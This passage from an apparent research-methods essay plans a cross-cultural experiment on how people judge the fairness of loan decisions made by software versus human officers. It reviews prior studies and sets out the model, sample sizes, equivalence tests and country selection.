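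Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's, by 0.33 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly until participants had seen the first mistake. If that mistake was part of a bias against women, fairness ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst. Starke and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which people were instead more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from algorithms than from humans.

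The label made no such difference in a German university. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied 329 students who were assigned course topics. The same matching algorithm assigned all the topics, but some lecturers said an AI had done it and others said they had done it themselves. Those who claimed to have done it themselves paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The average fairness rating was about 3.7 out of 5 for the AI and 3.8 for the lecturers.

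The results may differ because Mok and colleagues' participants saw obvious mistakes, while the students saw only one allocation. Everyone in the loan study should therefore read the same error rate, whoever decides. Otherwise people in one country may assume that the software makes many mistakes, and people in another that it makes few. The bank should also take the same time and charge the same price in every version, because Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that people's choices depended on cost, accuracy and speed.

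### Good news and bad news

People judge a decision more favourably when they benefit from it, and how much more seems to depend on who decides. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues report ten studies in which consumers reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a human. The difference was smaller for rejections. One of the researchers explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* that people find it easier to take credit for a success if a person decided, but blame the decision-maker for a rejection whether it was a person or an algorithm.

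Chao and Choi (2026) describe six experiments on workplace disputes in which participants won or lost a bonus or promotion. Participants judged favourable decisions equally fair whether a manager or an AI made them, but judged unfavourable decisions fairer when the AI made them. According to *For me or against me*, the full report of these experiments, this was because participants saw the AI as unemotional.

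In both sets of studies, the algorithm did better relative to the human when the news was bad, although the human came out ahead in one set and the AI in the other. Miazek and Bocian (2025) also found that self-interest affected fairness judgements less when an AI decided, but the evidence from the German university was against any such interaction.

If the loan story didn't mention the outcome, participants in a country where banks refuse most applicants might imagine a refusal, while participants elsewhere imagined an approval. The human–algorithm gap could then differ between the countries even if people in both held the same values. Randomising the outcome prevents this. It also avoids a problem in the university experiment, where students rated how favourable their topic was after receiving it. Some may have liked their topic better because they thought the process was fair.

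Participants should rate how much they like the result and how fair they think it is as separate questions. A person may be happy to get a loan that they think the bank should have refused. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) notes that researchers can empirically distinguish liking a result from thinking it fair.

The AI in Chao and Choi's study lost its advantage when they reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases. People in some countries may already have read this in newspapers, so researchers should ask participants at the end of the study what they have heard about biased software.

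### Disclosed rules and a chance to be heard

Disclosing the rules tests whether people who avoid uncertainty dislike software because it is opaque. Disclosing an error rate would be a worse test, because it reduces uncertainty but also draws attention to mistakes. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, asked 3,086 Germans about algorithms that assess borrowers, offenders, job applicants and people's health behaviour. On average, respondents thought that about a quarter of the decisions were wrong, but they would accept only error rates 14 to 21 percentage points below their estimates, so even an accurate error rate might put many people off.

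Researchers can easily write an explanation that has no effect. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, gave 929 Germans either no explanation of an AI's decisions, a short list of the factors it considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. They found evidence against any overall effect of the explanations on how fair people thought the process or outcome was.

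Explanations worked better in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). Its 267 participants read about a bank that refused a loan to an applicant called Kim. An explanation clearly improved their ratings of the information Kim received. Esch, Werner and colleagues hadn't asked about this. The loan study should therefore measure the fairness of the information as well as of the process and outcome. It should also state rules that people can check, such as refusing any loan whose repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income, and test whether participants remember them.

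Varying whether people get a chance to be heard would test why power distance might matter. In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, a right to contest the refusal improved ratings of the process, and this effect didn't depend on whether Kim received an explanation. This is some reason to expect that one experiment can vary both disclosed rules and the chance to be heard and still separate their effects.

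But a right to appeal isn't the same as being heard. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without a right to contest and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. In the loan study, rather than appealing afterward, applicants should explain any missed payments before the bank decides, and the story should say that the officer or the software took the explanation into account. This also keeps the two decision-makers distinct, because if a person reviewed the software's refusals, participants would partly be judging that person.

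### Measuring values before the story

Participants should answer the questions about their values at least a week before they read about the loan. People who have just read a story in which a bank refuses them a loan might express less respect for authority than usual. Questions about rules and hierarchy could also affect the fairness ratings if they came immediately before the story. Some people won't return for the second session, but these dropouts can't make the groups differ if the researchers wait until that session to assign the stories.

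The questionnaire should measure unease about the unfamiliar separately from liking for rules, since the two may have opposite effects. It should include several questions on each so that the researchers can test measurement invariance, which is whether the questions measure the same thing in each culture.

### Choosing the countries

A poor choice of countries can make two explanations impossible to separate. Across Denmark, Sweden, France and Turkey, for example, Hofstede's scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance have a correlation of 0.99. The eight countries below avoid this by including a richer, less corrupt country and a poorer, more corrupt one for each combination of high and low scores on the two dimensions.

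| | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance | Corruption index | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18 | 23 | 89 | High |
| Jamaica | 45 | 13 | About 45 | Low |
| Finland | 33 | 59 | 88 | High |
| Hungary | 46 | 82 | 40 | Middle |
| Singapore | 74 | 8 | 84 | High |
| India | 77 | 40 | About 40 | Low |
| France | 68 | 86 | 66 | High |
| Turkey | 66 | 85 | 31 | Middle |

The first two columns are scores from Geert Hofstede's data matrix. The third is the Corruption Perceptions Index score from Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*, where a higher score means less corruption. "High" output is above roughly 30,000 dollars a year and "low" is below 10,000.

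Across these eight countries, power distance and uncertainty avoidance correlate at only 0.15. Each correlates at about −0.4 with the corruption index, which is tolerable. Eight countries are too few to test a country-level explanation, but researchers can add others chosen the same way. Israel (13 on power distance and 81 on uncertainty avoidance) and Malaysia (104 and 36) would be especially useful because they are so far apart on both measures.

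These scores are only for choosing countries. Given the doubts about Hofstede's index of uncertainty avoidance, the analysis should use participants' own answers and the national averages of those answers. Researchers should also avoid the additional scores on the *Hofstede's globe* website, which describes them as estimates unfit for research.

### The model and what would refute each hypothesis

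For one cultural value, the model is

rating = a + b·A + c_within·(x − country mean) + c_between·(country mean) + d_within·A·(x − country mean) + d_between·A·(country mean) + u + v·A + error.

A is 1 if the software decided and 0 if the loan officer did, and x is the participant's score on the value. The term u is whatever else raises or lowers all ratings in a country. The term v lets the effect of the software differ between countries for reasons other than their average values.

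The most important coefficient is d_within, which measures how the effect of replacing the officer with software changes with a person's values, relative to other people in the same country. A negative d_within means the human–algorithm gap grows with the value. d_between measures how the effect changes with the country's average, but other differences between countries can distort it. c_within and c_between measure how values affect ratings of the loan officer, so they can't be used to answer the question.

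The full model includes all the measured values, the other three randomised features and the relevant interaction terms. Each hypothesis predicts the sign of the coefficient on a particular interaction term.

| Hypothesis | Product to examine | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|
| Software puts off people who avoid uncertainty | Software × uncertainty avoidance | Negative |
| Software appeals to people who avoid uncertainty | Software × uncertainty avoidance | Positive |
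| Disclosed rules make software more acceptable to them | Software × uncertainty avoidance × rules | Positive |
| People who accept hierarchy care less about being heard | Being heard × power distance | Negative |
| People who accept hierarchy want a person of rank to decide | Software × power distance | Negative |

A clear result in the opposite direction would refute a hypothesis, and so would an estimate precise enough to rule out any meaningful effect. A nonsignificant result alone would not refute it.

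To separate the two effects of power distance, researchers can compare an officer and software that both let people give their side, then compare the same kind of officer with software that doesn't.

Personal values can explain a difference between countries only if average values differ too. Suppose that d_within is −0.10 and that people in country A are on average one standard deviation higher in uncertainty avoidance than people in country B. Personal values would then make the gap 0.10 standard deviations larger in A. If the observed difference were 0.30, they would account for a third of it. (These numbers are invented.)

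### How many participants

Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect they would treat as negligible. For d_within, a reasonable threshold is 0.10 standard deviations of the ratings for each standard deviation of the value. At that threshold, the gap would differ by 0.20 standard deviations between people one standard deviation above and below the average value, which is about the size of the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found.

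If half of the N participants read about each decision-maker, the standard error of d_within is about 2 ÷ √N. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

N = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.10)², or about 3,100.

If the values questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, the required sample rises to about 4,500 people. Mok and colleagues had 179 participants, enough to detect the overall gap but far too few to learn whether it varied with people's values.

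Simulation gives a better answer than this formula because it can account for dropouts, rating scales with a ceiling and differences between countries. The steps are as follows.

1. Assume a true d_within of 0.10, along with plausible values for everything else in the model.
2. Generate artificial answers for the planned countries and participants.
3. Fit the planned model and record whether d_within is significant.
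4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Set d_within to zero and repeat, to check how often the analysis finds an effect that isn't there.

The researchers should then preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis before collecting data. This stops them from testing several measures of uncertainty avoidance and reporting only the one that worked. Before preregistering, it also helps to try the analysis on simulated data. Esch, Fares and colleagues preregistered a model with separate effects for each course and each student, but they couldn't fit it properly and had to drop the student effects. A simulation would probably have revealed the problem.

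### Showing that an effect is negligible

An equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. If the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for d_within lies between −0.10 and 0.10, the researchers can reject any effect of 0.10 or larger in either direction. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each limit.

Whether the university experiment passes the test depends on the limits. The lecturers' average fairness rating was about 0.07 points higher than the AI's. If we assume a standard deviation of 1 and treat the students as independent, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.25. The experiment would therefore pass with limits of ±0.3 but fail with limits of ±0.2. The true interval is probably wider because the researchers assigned whole courses to each condition.

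Esch, Fares and colleagues used Bayes factors instead and found their data about five times more likely if the label had no effect than under the alternative they specified. Both methods can provide evidence that an effect is negligible, but only the equivalence test directly shows how large an effect is still compatible with the data.

If the true effect were zero, an equivalence test in the loan study using the same questionnaire would need about 4,900 people to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the effect lies within ±0.10.

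### Dividing the budget between countries and people

Each new country brings fixed costs, such as translation and ethical approval. For the most precise estimate of d_between, the best number of people per country is

√[(cost per country ÷ cost per person) × (4σ² ÷ τ²)],

where σ² is the variance of ratings within a country and τ² is the variance of v, the unexplained differences between countries in the effect of the software. The 4 appears because only half of the participants read about each decision-maker.

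Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country costs 5,000 euros and each participant 5 euros, σ is 1, τ is 0.15, and the budget is 200,000 euros. The formula gives about 420 people per country, and the budget is enough for 28 countries. The table compares this with two other ways of spending the money.

| Countries | People per country | Total | Variance of the d_between estimate (best design = 1) |
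|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 2.1 |
| 28 | 420 | About 11,800 | 1.0 |
| 35 | 143 | About 5,000 | 1.3 |

All three designs have enough people to test d_within. The middle design would also detect a difference of about 0.12 in d_within between approvals and refusals, or between disclosed and undisclosed rules. But it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting d_between only if the true value were about 0.2 or more, assuming that the standard deviation of national averages is half that of people within a country. The researchers should therefore make d_within their main test.

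### What random assignment can't do

Random assignment shows how replacing the officer with software changes ratings, both on average and among people with particular values. It can't show that those values cause people to react differently to software, because the values themselves aren't randomly assigned. People who like rules may also be older, for example, and their age could explain the difference.

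Researchers can partly check this by letting the effect of the software vary with age, education and experience with AI as well as with values. If d_within hardly changes, these characteristics probably don't explain it. If it shrinks, experience with AI could be a confounder or a mediator. Unmeasured characteristics could also affect d_within, however large the sample.

Several other designs can help, each with different weaknesses.

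**Children of migrants.** Researchers could run the loan experiment with people born in Germany to parents from many countries, and test whether the gap varies with average values in the parents' countries. But migrants aren't typical of the countries they left, and their children may have adopted German values. Comparing only people with similar incomes and experiences of discrimination would also require a large sample.

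A study could compare regions within one country. French- and German-speaking Swiss people live under the same federal laws, sometimes only a few kilometres apart. If values change abruptly at the language border but incomes don't, a change there in how people judge algorithmic decisions would be hard to attribute to wealth. But the two groups read different newspapers and would answer in different languages, so media coverage or translation could produce the same result.

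Researchers can't assign people a culture, but they can randomly remind some of them of a cultural value, a method called priming. For example, half of the participants might write about a time when clear rules helped them, and the others about an ordinary day. If the first group then rated software more favourably, a liking for rules would be a plausible cause. But a few minutes of writing is very different from growing up in a society that values rules. The task may also change people's mood or reveal what the researchers expect, and a null result could mean that the reminder was too weak.

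Researchers could test choices with real consequences by letting participants earn money and then choose whether a person or an algorithm divides it. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60 per cent chose an algorithm to redistribute their earnings, whereas Kaiser and colleagues' participants mostly preferred humans in hypothetical situations with serious risks. The two studies' tasks were too different to show whether real money caused the contrast. Researchers could also measure how much of their earnings people would give up to have a human decide, which avoids the problem of rating scales. However, choices about a few euros may reveal little about how people judge loan decisions, and giving up the same share of the payment may matter more to poorer participants.

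Banks and benefits offices have records of how often people appeal decisions made by software and by staff. These records concern real losses, but software may handle the simpler cases, which people have less reason to appeal. The comparison would be fairer if a bank or benefits office introduced software at randomly chosen branches first, and if applicants knew whether software or staff had made the decision.

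Appeals also depend on whether people expect them to work. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes social media users who received no clear instructions for appealing, or no reply when they appealed. Chao and Choi found that people were less inclined to appeal against an AI's unfavourable decision because they thought it fairer. In an office's records, people who didn't appeal for this reason would look the same as people who gave up because they thought nobody would read their appeal.
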